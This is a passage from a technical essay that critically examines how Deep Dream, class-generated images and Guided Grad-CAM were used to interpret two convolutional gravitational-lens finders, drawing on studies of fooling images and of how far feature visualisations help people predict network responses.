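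Squaring the activations produces the feedback. If one unit has an activation of 3 and another has 1, the gradient pushes the first unit three times as hard, so the strongest responses at the start tend to take over. The random shifts keep a pattern from depending on one exact alignment with the network's pooling blocks. The different sizes matter because a kernel covers a fixed number of pixels, so it spans more of the scene when the picture is small. A pattern that appears in the smallest version ends up nearly three times as large in the final image.

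### What the lens study changed

Wilde and colleagues use the name Deep Dream for a simpler method. They start from a simulated galaxy image and change it to raise the output for "lens" or "non-lens", rather than the activity of a whole layer. When they start from noise instead, they call the result a class-generated image. They don't mention random shifts, changes of scale or any constraint to keep the image looking natural.

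| | What rises | Start | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2015 code | Activity of a whole layer | Photograph | 10 at each of 4 sizes |
| Class-generated image | Output for the target class | Random noise | 5,000 at rate 0.1 |
| Deep Dream in the lens study | Output for the target class | Simulated lens or non-lens | 1,000 at rate 0.001 |

In the lens study, Deep Dream takes 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001, while the noise procedure takes 5,000 steps at 0.1. Under the plain update, Deep Dream therefore moves a pixel by exactly its average gradient along the way, and the noise procedure moves it by 500 times that average. If a pixel's gradient stayed at 0.02, Deep Dream would brighten it by 0.02, which is hardly visible, and the noise procedure would brighten it by 10, which is ten times the whole permitted range. Gradients usually change during the process, and clipping would keep pixels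 within the range, but Wilde and colleagues don't say whether they clipped. So the Deep Dream images show fairly small changes to one particular galaxy, whereas the class-generated images may be far from anything in the training set.

### Do two outputs give the network two concepts?

The targets "lens" and "non-lens" seem to offer two separate views into the network. Wilde and colleagues chose two outputs for this reason, arguing that a single output would give the network a representation, or schema, only of its target class. The softmax score doesn't support this, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits:

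p(lens) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Logits of 3 and 1 give a lens score of 0.88, and so do logits of 103 and 101.

Training depends on the same difference. For an image of a lens, the gradient of the loss −ln *p* is −(1 − *p*) with respect to *a* and +(1 − *p*) with respect to *b*, so each training step pushes *a* up exactly as hard as it pushes *b* down. In OU-200, each logit is a weighted sum of the same 350 numbers from the layer before, plus a constant. Whenever training adds something to one of the lens weights, it subtracts the same amount from the matching non-lens weight. This remains true with Adam, the optimiser that Wilde and colleagues used, because Adam scales each update by the size of that weight's past gradients, and the sizes are equal for the two. (It would not be exactly true with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they report none.)

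Training therefore leaves the sum of each pair of weights in the last layer at its random starting value and changes only the difference between them. A network with one output and those 350 differences as its weights would give each image the same score as the two-output network does.

Such a network could still have learned what non-lenses look like. If spiral arms are good evidence against a lens, training can produce kernels that respond to spiral arms and give those responses a negative weight, whether the network has one output or two. Finding out whether OU-200 contains such kernels would require examining its earlier layers.

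Wilde and colleagues write that they maximised the output for the target class, but they don't specify whether this is the softmax score or the logit. If it is the softmax score, the scores for "lens" and "non-lens" add up to one, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. From the same starting image, the first step towards "non-lens" is then the exact reverse of the first step towards "lens". Later steps are no longer exact reverses because the images have become different, but a ring that turns blue for "lens" and red for "non-lens" would still be largely the same finding.

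If they raised the logits, there is a different problem. The non-lens logit can be written as

b = ½(a + b) − ½(a − b).

The second term contains what the last layer learned to tell the classes apart. The first term combines the 350 features using random weights that training never corrected, so some of what appears in a "non-lens" image may be unrelated to the classification. How much is unrelated depends on how large the learned differences are compared with the random sums. Raising and lowering a − b directly would avoid this problem.

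### Images made from noise

The noise is identical in all four bands, so the starting image is grey and any colour in the result comes from the network's gradients. In the published pictures, as in the kernel images, red is the H band, green is J and blue is Y.

With "lens" as the target, OU-66 produces a large blue ring with a mostly red interior. The galaxy in the middle of a ring is the lens and the source forms the ring, so Wilde and colleagues must have made a slip when they took the red area as a sign that the network expects a red source galaxy there. Their discussion correctly describes a blue ring around a red centre. The ring also sits in a slightly different place in each band. Real rings don't shift this visibly between bands, so the network's score evidently doesn't require the bands to line up.

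OU-200 produces a much less recognisable image, with a small blob at the top left and a diagonal structure from bottom left to top right. Most of it is blue, with strong yellow and red curves across the centre. Wilde and colleagues suggest these curves are arcs. They may be right, but the target class probably influenced this description. When OU-66 produced blue-green diagonal features with "non-lens" as the target, they suggested the features might be galaxies. A simple check would be to show the images to astronomers who don't know the target.

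For "non-lens", both networks produce a large blue and green blob in the centre. Wilde and colleagues conclude that the networks associate non-lenses with large blue features there. Together with OU-66's lens image, this suggests that red light at the centre counts for a lens and blue light counts against it. That rule would be useful in the simulations if most of their lens galaxies are red ellipticals, as they are on the real sky. But the blob could equally appear because Deep Dream is covering the central region with light that spoils any contrast between a ring and its centre.

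In a later talk, *Where & Why*, Wilde sums up the non-lens evidence by saying that the network responds to "isolated systems". The central blob fits this description, but one of the Deep Dream images is harder to reconcile with it. When the target was "non-lens", OU-200 added several round spots around a lens. Wilde and colleagues read those spots as a sign that the network associates several peaks of light with non-lenses, which is nearly the opposite of an isolated object.

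The colours may also depend partly on the type of network. According to Ozbulak's documentation, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms, class images from AlexNet tend to have greenish artefacts, those from another family of networks look better, and the results vary with the constraint applied. The documentation also includes a separate set of "fooling images", which are unrecognisable patterns, also made by gradient ascent, that a network confidently assigns to a class. Experiments are needed to determine how far generated images in general can be trusted.

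### Images made from galaxies

For Deep Dream, Wilde and colleagues show one simulated non-lens and one simulated lens, each pushed towards both classes by both networks.

| Start → target | OU-66 | OU-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lens → non-lens | Blue-green diagonal features | Hardly any change |
| Non-lens → lens | A blocky arc below the central galaxy | A rounder arc to the right of the central galaxy |
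| Lens → lens | Ring brighter and bluer, with gaps closed; often a red and yellow feature inside it | Ring brighter and bluer, with gaps closed |
| Lens → non-lens | Ring broken in two and both pieces straightened, with little change of colour | Ring turned red, with several round spots |

The results for the "lens" target are the most convincing. Two networks with different architectures and resolutions both added an arc next to a galaxy that had none, and both turned partial arcs into complete rings, although nothing specified where to add light. This would be hard to explain if the networks ignored arcs and responded only to, say, the overall colour of the image. The new arcs also have a colour gradient across them, which Wilde and colleagues interpret as a sign that the networks respond to colour changes within a feature.

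It is less clear why one arc appeared below the galaxy and the other to its right. Deep Dream may have amplified a faint smudge or noise that was already in those places in the starting image. The cause may instead be the dense layers, whose weights differ from one position to another. Rotating the starting image by 90 degrees and repeating the process would help distinguish between these explanations. If the arcs rotated with the galaxy, something in the image had determined their positions.

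OU-200 left the non-lens almost unchanged when the target was "non-lens". If the procedure raised the softmax score and the image already scored close to 1 for "non-lens", the gradient would have been nearly zero from the start. The lack of change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this galaxy already had every feature of the class.

### Does OU-200 rely on colour and OU-66 on shape?

Wilde and colleagues draw their boldest conclusion from the last row of the table. They infer that OU-200 relies heavily on colour, since it turned the ring red, and that OU-66 relies mainly on shape, since it broke up the ring but changed its colour little. They add that the straightened pieces resemble edge-on spirals, which OU-66 may have learned to treat as non-lenses. If they are right, OU-200 would be more likely than OU-66 to reject a lens with a red source.

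Other evidence in the same paper suggests that OU-66 does use colour. Its class-generated image has the clearer contrast between a blue ring and a red centre, its deep kernels produced blue-green patches on red, and it made the ring bluer when the target was "lens". Wilde and colleagues also warn that OU-66 may have a colour bias and struggle with red sources. The results could be consistent if OU-66 uses colour but breaking the ring lowered the score faster for this particular lens. The last row would then reflect this one image more than the network. Wilde and colleagues report no counts over many starting images, saying only that OU-66 "often" adds the red and yellow feature.

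Pixel size could also explain some of the difference. A typical ring is about six pixels across in OU-66, so darkening a few pixels is enough to break it, and the remaining pieces are so short that they would look fairly straight anyway. In OU-200 the pixels are a third as wide, so a gap of the same size on the sky covers about nine times as many. Pixel size is probably also part of the reason the arc from OU-66 is blocky and the one from OU-200 is rounder.

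A red ring in the output also doesn't prove that the network compares colours. Suppose that OU-200 had a kernel that detects curves using only the J and Y bands, where the simulated arcs stand out. A pale blue ring pixel might have a brightness of 0.4 in H, 0.5 in J and 0.6 in Y. To weaken the kernel's response, the procedure would remove light from J and Y, leaving perhaps 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The ring would then look red in the published colour scheme, even though the kernel responds to shape. Wilde and colleagues don't describe what happened to the ring in the VIS band, where its shape is sharpest. They also brightened the near-infrared pictures by 150% for display, which can wash out the colour of bright pixels once one band reaches its maximum.

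In their discussion, they make the stronger claim that OU-200 has been shown "to actively associate the 'non-lens' class with red Einstein rings". But its training set had no red rings, so the network can't have learned this association from examples. At most, the image shows how OU-200 extends what it learned about blue rings to a kind of object it had never been given.

A survey would miss different lenses depending on which mechanism the network uses. A network that compares colours might reject any red ring, however bright. One that detects curves in J and Y would reject only red rings that are too faint in those bands, and longer exposures could recover some of them. Brightening a simulated ring in the H band alone would distinguish the two mechanisms. The ring would become redder without changing in J or Y, so the score should fall if the network compares colours and stay the same if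 it detects curves in those bands.

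## How far can generated images be trusted?

An explanation of a lens finder should help astronomers predict how the network will score galaxies it hasn't processed. The image in which gradient ascent on OU-200 turned a ring red is useful if red rings in a survey also get low scores. Gradient ascent doesn't guarantee this, because it only finds changes that affect the score of one starting image, and those changes may have little to do with what affects scores in telescope images.

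### Unrecognisable images with near-perfect scores

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that people couldn't recognise but networks classified with near certainty. They tested AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random, keeps the highest-scoring version for each class and repeats. With LeNet, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static but scored at least 99.99% for a digit.

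Static was less effective at fooling AlexNet, with a median score of 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns with symmetry and repetition scored much higher, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the softmax score, which is close to how Wilde and colleagues made their class-generated images. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable, but their scores reached 99.99%.

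The patterned images contained clues to their labels. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. But people could usually see the connection only after learning the label. Many images also repeated one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the networks had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. A lens finder with the same weakness might give a high score to pieces of blue arc in an arrangement that no lens could produce.

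Their explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, while real pictures occupy only a tiny part of it. OU-200 has to classify static, a blank frame or a photograph of a cat as either "lens" or "non-lens". Having only two classes may also make extreme scores easier to reach. For a score of 99.99%, the lens logit needs to exceed the other one by 9.2. With 1,000 classes and equal logits for the other 999, the lead would have to be 16.1. (This is only a rough comparison, because logits in different networks needn't have the same scale.)

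As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues added such images to the training set as a class of their own. This made no difference for LeNet, even after 15 rounds of retraining, because evolution always found new images that scored 99.99%. For AlexNet, the median score fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet had largely learned to recognise the style of the generated patterns, and it put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same technique into the new class.

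Some features of a generated image are specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues exchanged images between two versions of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The most likely class was the same in both versions for 64.4% of the images. Confidence in that class was at least 99% in both versions for only 6.1% of the images, although many had not reached 99% in the original network either. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the most likely class matched for about one image in five.

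### Do generated and natural images activate the same units?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They did this by altering networks so that the visualisations became arbitrary pictures while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Nobody has reason to alter a lens finder this way, so their comparison within an ordinary network is more relevant here.

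For this they used GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, and generated images for its class outputs. If a generated cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in each layer with a rank correlation *r*, which is high when two images put the units in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class would give 1 and two photographs of different classes would give 0:

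similarity = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

For example, suppose *r* is 0.5 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.35 for a cat and a generated cat. The similarity is then 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

The measured similarity was close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with an aeroplane as with a generated cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a line drawing of a cat might also activate unusual units in the early layers and still show correctly what the output responds to. But the result is a strong reason not to infer the intermediate steps from a generated image. For instance, an arc in an image generated for the lens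 class doesn't show that the network uses arc-detecting kernels to recognise real lenses.

### What the highest-scoring image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a unit's responses to other images from a perfect visualisation, which shows the images that give the unit its highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between these two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of predicting from this information is guaranteed to do better, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

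A simplified lens finder shows why. Suppose its score depends only on how blue a ring is (*B*) and how complete it is (*C*), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = w × B + (1 − w) × C.

For any *w* between 0 and 1, a complete blue ring scores highest and a broken red ring scores lowest. A complete red ring scores 1 − *w*, so a network with *w* = 0.1 would score it 0.9 and find it, while a network with *w* = 0.9 would score it 0.1 and miss it. Activation maximisation would still produce the same blue ring for both networks.

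Reliably predicting the response to a new image requires much stronger knowledge of how the response varies. It is possible if the response is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If the response can change only slowly, someone who knows the limit on its rate of change can at least tell whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum. OU-200's logits are piecewise affine functions of the pixels (linear within each of many regions), which does not guarantee reliable prediction.

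This result concerns the worst case, so generated images may still be useful in practice. It also applies less directly to Deep Dream, which Wilde and colleagues stopped after fairly small changes. In the simplified example, the first steps from a pale, patchy ring would change *B* and *C* in the proportion w : (1 − w), so comparing the changes would reveal *w*. The Deep Dream images may therefore be more informative about colour and shape than those made from noise. In a real network, though, the gradient differs from image to image, so the proportion found for one galaxy may not hold for another.

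### Do generated images help people predict?

Borowski and colleagues found that natural images helped people predict what activates feature maps in GoogLeNet more than generated images did. Participants looked at nine images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The new photographs also came from the two extremes, to make the task as easy as possible.

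One argument for generated images is that they can separate features that usually occur together in photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still makes this argument, stating that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If so, people who have studied the generated images for a unit should know which part of a photograph matters to it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place, and asked 323 people online, as well as two of themselves as experts, which version would activate the unit more strongly.

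In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants.

| Experiment | No examples | Generated images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Same task, 23 people | | 72% | 91% |
| Same 23 people, one example instead of 18 | | About 65% | 73% |
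| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered squares | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, nine networks | | Lower than natural in all nine | About 80% |

Guessing gives 50% in every row. Generated images clearly help, but natural examples help more in the easier task. The two helped about equally in the test with covered squares, where generated images should have had an advantage. Choosing the version in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63% in that test. Expertise made little difference in either task. Borowski and colleagues also found that feature maps hand-picked for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, so the choice of feature maps doesn't explain the poor performance.

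Borowski and colleagues used natural test images, which may give natural examples an unfair advantage over generated ones. They defend this choice on the grounds that people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural images, which is certainly true in a telescope survey.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people about photographs with slightly less extreme responses, from the 99th percentile, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with generated images dropped almost to chance, and accuracy with natural images also fell sharply. This result is more worrying for lens finding because whether a survey finds a lens often depends on images with middling scores, near the 0.5 threshold, and people predict those much less well than the extremes.

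### Regularisers and natural-image priors

Supporters of generated images reply that better optimisation can solve many of these problems. The usual approach is to add a regulariser, a penalty on unnatural images, so that the procedure raises

S(x) − λR(x)

instead of *S* alone. *R* is large for images that look unnatural, and λ determines how much this counts. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes penalties that smooth the image or discourage extreme pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues found that regularisation made their images more recognisable but lowered the scores slightly.

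A regulariser can also introduce features that have nothing to do with the network, or remove ones that do. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. On a black background, 36 pixels of brightness 1 have a total variation of 24 when arranged as a 6 by 6 block, and 40 when arranged as a 2 by 18 strip. The penalty therefore favours a blob over an arc with the same amount of light. In an image generated from a lens finder, this could suppress the arc researchers hope to find.

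A widely used method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 adds other random transformations, such as small rotations, to the random shifts in the 2015 Deep Dream code. It can also generate several different images for one unit, in case the unit responds to more than one thing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses this method because plain gradient ascent often produces fine-grained artefacts similar to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. But these improvements don't resolve the criticisms above, because Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 method for their comparison, and the human experiments used it too, with up to nine strongly activating images per unit.

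MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a stricter constraint. It fixes the amount of coarse and fine detail at the average for natural images and changes only how that detail is arranged. For a lens finder, the average would have to come from images of the sky. Even then, an image could have the right amount of detail at every scale without showing a galaxy that could exist.

Another option is to train the network to resist adversarial examples. In the 2023 experiment, generated images were significantly more helpful for a network trained this way than for the ordinary version, though natural images remained far better. This is one of the few changes with measured evidence that it improves prediction and not just appearance. But the images explain the retrained network, so they would be of little use for understanding a lens finder that had already searched a survey.

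Researchers are still trying to make the images more natural without distorting what they show. *VITAL* (2025) uses what it calls distribution alignment to try to make them easier to understand. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases of their own, and that methods that get natural-looking images from a text-guided generator lose information when they translate an image into a text prompt. Its alternative, EnergyDPS, is meant to avoid this loss. *Probing the Probes* reports that generated images for concepts such as "boat" and "cat" exaggerate features of those concepts and are consistent with the strongest natural examples. This is encouraging, but a picture can look right without helping anyone predict the response to a new image. The human experiments used the 2017 method, so someone would have to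 repeat them with the newer methods to find out whether prediction has improved.

### Which checks would help for the lens networks?

Wilde and colleagues show only twelve images for the class outputs, four made from noise and eight from two simulated galaxies. Their description suggests that they used no regulariser. If so, the arcs can't have come from a regulariser that favours smooth shapes. The images made from noise are the least trustworthy because they start as bright static across the whole frame, very unlike a few galaxies on a dark sky, and their pixels may have drifted outside the range from 0 to 1.

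Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore a network and not to confirm a conclusion. For the lens networks, that would mean treating "OU-200 relies on colour and OU-66 on shape" as a hypothesis to test. Several checks would be fairly cheap:

- **Use many starting images.** OU-200 turned the one ring that Wilde and colleagues show red. Even if it did this to only one ring in 20, there would be a 5% chance of seeing it in a single attempt. By the same standard, 20 red rings out of 20 would rule out any rate below 86%.
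- **Retrain the networks.** Training each design several times from different random weights would show which features reappear. The networks could also score each other's images. With only two classes they would often agree by chance, so the difference between the logits would be more informative than the label.
- **Compare the activations.** The similarity measure used by Geirhos and colleagues would work here with simulated lenses and non-lenses in place of cats and aeroplanes. It would show in which layers, if any, a generated lens resembles a simulated one.
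- **Ask astronomers to predict scores.** One group could study generated images, another could study high-scoring simulated lenses and a third could see no examples. All three would then choose which of two new images the network scores higher, including pairs near the threshold.

The most direct test would change the suspected features in realistic simulations. For each lens, a simulator could produce an intact ring and a ring broken into arcs, each in blue and in red, while keeping the total brightness the same. It could break the ring by moving the source slightly off-centre, as happens on the real sky. If Wilde and colleagues are right, making the ring red should reduce a − b more than breaking it in OU-200, and less in OU-66. In the simplified example, the first change reduces a − b by *w* and the second by 1 − *w*, so the test would measure *w*, which cannot be determined from the highest-scoring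 image. The proportion of red rings that fall below the threshold while their blue versions stay above it could then be used to estimate how many lenses a search misses because of their colour.

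## How does Guided Grad-CAM work, and what does it highlight?

Unlike Deep Dream, Guided Grad-CAM leaves the image unchanged, so astronomers can apply it to real galaxies without producing unnatural images. It multiplies a saliency map from Grad-CAM, which uses the last feature maps to mark large regions, by one from guided backpropagation, which marks individual pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM and this combination in *Grad-CAM* (2017), taking guided backpropagation from a 2014 paper by Springenberg and colleagues.

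### Grad-CAM

For a lens finder, Grad-CAM has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, after the ReLU. OU-200 has 20 of them, each with 6 by 6 cells.
2. Backpropagate from the lens logit *a* to these maps, which gives each cell a gradient.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each map. This average, α, is the map's weight.
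4. Multiply each map *A* by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₀A₂₀).

Take a smaller network with only two maps of 2 by 2 cells, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2:

```
Map 1     Map 2     0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2     After ReLU
1  0      0  3            0.5  -0.6                0.5  0
0  2      1  0           -0.2   1.0                0    1
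```

The strongest response is the 3 in map 2, but that corner ends up blank because map 2 has a negative weight for the lens class. The bottom right corner, where map 1 responds most strongly, gets the highest value. If the non-lens logit were the exact opposite of the lens logit, a map for "non-lens" would use weights of −0.5 and 0.2 and would mark the two corners that are blank in the lens map.

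OU-200's two logits, *a* and *b*, aren't exact opposites, because each depends partly on random weights that training never corrected. A Grad-CAM map for *a* can therefore mark a region that raises both logits equally and doesn't affect the classification. Using *a* − *b* as the target would avoid this.

### Guided backpropagation

An ordinary gradient map has a value for every pixel, but each pixel contributes so little to the score that, according to Jacobs and colleagues, these maps are noisy and show at best a fuzzy area.

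Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner picture by changing what happens at each ReLU on the way back to the image. The ordinary rule blocks the gradient where the ReLU's input was negative. The guided rule also blocks the gradient if it is itself negative:

| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Ordinary rule passes on | Guided rule passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
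| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is easy to program. Coders Kitchen's *Guided Backpropagation with PyTorch and TensorFlow* replaces negative gradients with zero after each ReLU's ordinary backward step. OU-200 has seven ReLUs between the image and the logits, one after each convolution and one after the first dense layer, so the method removes negative gradients at seven points.

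The result is no longer a gradient, and it can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that the brightness *x* of one pixel feeds two units, and the score is

S = 2 × ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x).

For positive *x* this equals −x, so brightening the pixel lowers the score and the true gradient is −1. Guided backpropagation deletes the −3 but keeps the 2, so it marks the pixel as evidence for a lens. This could happen with a blue streak that activates both a kernel that responds to arcs and one that responds to spiral arms. Wilde and colleagues write that the method shows areas with a positive effect on the classification, but it can also show areas whose overall effect is negative.

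### The product

The last step is to enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map. A pixel gets a high value only if guided backpropagation marks it and it lies in a region that Grad-CAM marks. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the product as high-resolution and concept-specific.

Wilde and colleagues show the original image wherever the product of the two maps is at least 0.05 and hide the rest. A pixel with a guided value of 0.08 stays visible where the Grad-CAM value is 1 but disappears where it is 0.5, because the product is then 0.04. They don't say how they scaled the maps, so it is hard to tell how strict the threshold is or whether it is equally strict for every image. The display also makes the results look more precise than they are, because any part of an arc that passes the threshold looks as sharp as in the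 original image, even if the map that selected it is rough.

### How precisely can a 6 by 6 map locate an arc?

Each cell of OU-200's Grad-CAM map covers 3.3 arcseconds of an image 20 arcseconds wide. A typical Einstein ring is about 1.7 arcseconds across, so the ring and the galaxy inside it can fit into a single cell. When they do, Grad-CAM alone can't show which of the two mattered. If the Guided Grad-CAM image separates them, that detail must come from guided backpropagation.

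Stretching also puts the cells in the wrong places. Each cell depends on a patch 116 pixels wide. Because the network doesn't pad its images, every patch has to fit inside the image, so no patch can have its centre near the border. Tracing the layers backwards gives the following positions, counting pixels from 0 to 199:

| Column of cells | True centre of its patch | Centre after stretching | Shift (arcsec) |
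|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 to the left |
| 2 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 2.4 to the left |
| 3 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 0.7 to the left |
| 4 | 105.5 | 116.2 | 1.1 to the right |
| 5 | 121.5 | 149.5 | 2.8 to the right |
| 6 | 137.5 | 182.8 | 4.5 to the right |

The rows shift in the same way. (The patches in the last column end at pixel 195, so the final four columns of pixels have no influence on the score at all.)

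This can hide an arc that the network used. Suppose an arc lies at pixel 137, about 3.8 arcseconds to the right of the image centre, and only the last column of cells responds to it. Stretching moves that response to around pixel 183. The Grad-CAM value at the arc is then zero, so the product there is also zero. If an unrelated galaxy lies at pixel 183, the final picture may highlight that galaxy instead.

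Wilde and colleagues don't say how they enlarged the map. If they stretched it, the error would be small for the known compound lenses, which they centred in the image, but could be large for the simulated lenses, which can be anywhere in it. A better method would put each cell's value at the true centre of its patch and interpolate between these points. The result would still be approximate, because a cell can respond to anything in an area 11.6 arcseconds wide. OU-66's maps would be even coarser, with 4 by 4 cells that each depend on a patch about 16 arcseconds wide.

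### Why averaging the gradients can mislead

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which treats a response as equally important wherever it occurs. This is correct for lens finders that apply global average pooling after the last convolution, because their dense layers receive only the mean of each feature map. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. *AgileLens* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Euclid lens finder of this type.

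OU-200 instead has separate dense-layer weights for each of the 36 positions. Suppose that one of its kernels responds to blue light, and that blue light counts against a lens in the four central cells but for a lens in the other 32. The Deep Dream images suggested a rule of this kind. If the gradient is −1 in each central cell and 0.25 in each outer cell, the average is

(32 × 0.25 − 4 × 1) / 36 = 0.11.

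Because this weight is positive, Grad-CAM counts the kernel's response as evidence for a lens wherever it occurs in the image. If a galaxy has a blue centre, Grad-CAM could therefore highlight the region that lowered the score.

HiResCAM, a method by Draelos and Carin, avoids this by leaving out the averaging. It multiplies the response in each cell by that cell's own gradient, and only then adds up the maps. The following gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2, so they are consistent with the weights in the earlier example:

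```
Gradients, map 1     Gradients, map 2     HiResCAM
 2.0   0.5           -0.5   0.4            2.0   1.2
 0.5  -1.0           -0.9   0.2           -0.9  -2.0
```

Grad-CAM gives its highest value to the bottom right corner, but HiResCAM gives that corner −2. If a single dense layer turns the maps into the logit, HiResCAM is right, because removing the responses in that corner would raise the logit by 2. HiResCAM's four values add up to 0.3, which is the logit minus a constant.

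This would not be quite exact for OU-200, which has two dense layers with a ReLU between them. The values would still add up to the logit apart from a constant, but the constant depends on which of the 350 units in the first dense layer are active. Removing the responses in a whole cell could switch some of those units on or off, so the logit might change by more or less than the map indicates. HiResCAM would suit OU-200 better than Grad-CAM because it takes the position of each response into account, but its map would also be 6 by 6.

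In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) tested HiResCAM as a faster alternative to occlusion on a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope images of tissue. Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and records how the score changes. The other candidates were CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalises; Grad-CAM++, a later variant; and layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses a set of rules to distribute the score over the pixels. HiResCAM took 2.2 minutes for one slide, compared with 27 minutes for occlusion.

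To test whether the maps marked what the network used, Krebs and colleagues removed between 10% and 50% of the pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how much the score fell. HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM++ all did better than occlusion, although HiResCAM fell behind the other two when more of the image was removed. HiResCAM's maps also agreed well with the occlusion maps. A pathologist found that HiResCAM and CAM detected the known cancer patterns, but that HiResCAM produced many more false positives. Based on all these results, the researchers chose HiResCAM.

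The study shows that HiResCAM can be a practical substitute for occlusion, but it doesn't measure the harm done by averaging, because it didn't include the original Grad-CAM. The network also ends with global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each feature map. Krebs and colleagues acknowledge that HiResCAM's theoretical guarantee doesn't directly apply to this design. If the strongest response disappears, the next strongest takes its place, so the score may fall by less than the map suggests. Counting agreement with occlusion as a strength is also a little odd, because occlusion did worse in the removal test.

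### What the OU-200 maps highlight

Wilde and colleagues applied Guided Grad-CAM to OU-200 only. They found that most of the pictures highlight the lensed light:

| Images | What Guided Grad-CAM highlights |
|---|---|
| Simulated double rings | Parts of both rings in four of six images |
| SDSS J1148+1930 | Large sections of the lensed light |
| SDSS J0946+1006 | Mainly the brightest arc, with a small area of the fainter lens |
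| SL2S J02176-0513 and HSC J142449-005322 | Large sections of the lensed light in one, small sections of the ring in the other |

The last row combines two systems because the text attributes both results to SL2S J02176-0513 and never mentions HSC J142449-005322. One of the two attributions must be a mistake, but the text doesn't show which. OU-200 gave SL2S J02176-0513 a score of 0.985 and HSC J142449-005322 a score of 0.710. The small sections may belong to the HSC system because it scored lower, but a lower score doesn't have to mean a smaller highlighted area.

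These results support the evidence from Deep Dream that arcs affect OU-200's score. Following the network's gradients in Deep Dream produced new arcs, while Guided Grad-CAM marks arcs that were already in the image. The two methods aren't fully independent, though, because both use gradients from the same network.

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison. Every picture shows a lens, so it is unclear whether the method would also highlight the arms of a spiral galaxy that OU-200 correctly rejects. The images are mostly dark sky with a few bright objects, and guided backpropagation tends to bring out edges, so the arcs might stand out even if the network had learned little about lenses. (Researchers can test for this by randomising the network's weights and making the maps again.)

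Comparing lenses that OU-200 finds with lenses that it misses would also help. Wilde and colleagues don't say whether any of the highlighted simulations were missed lenses. Grad-CAM can produce a map for "lens" even when the lens score is close to zero, because some regions may raise the logit while others lower it by more. If the maps for missed lenses also highlight the arcs, the low scores must have another cause, such as the arcs' colour or something elsewhere in the image.

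The maps suggest why a network trained only on single lenses can also find compound lenses. A compound lens contains at least one arc or ring like those in the training set, and this may be enough for a high score. The highlights in the known systems fit this explanation, since they usually cover only one of the two lenses. However, the other lens may still contribute to the score, but too little to pass the threshold. The result for the double rings is also uncertain, because finding both rings in four of six images is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Simulating the same system with and without its second ring would show how much that ring adds to the score.

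### Results from other lens finders

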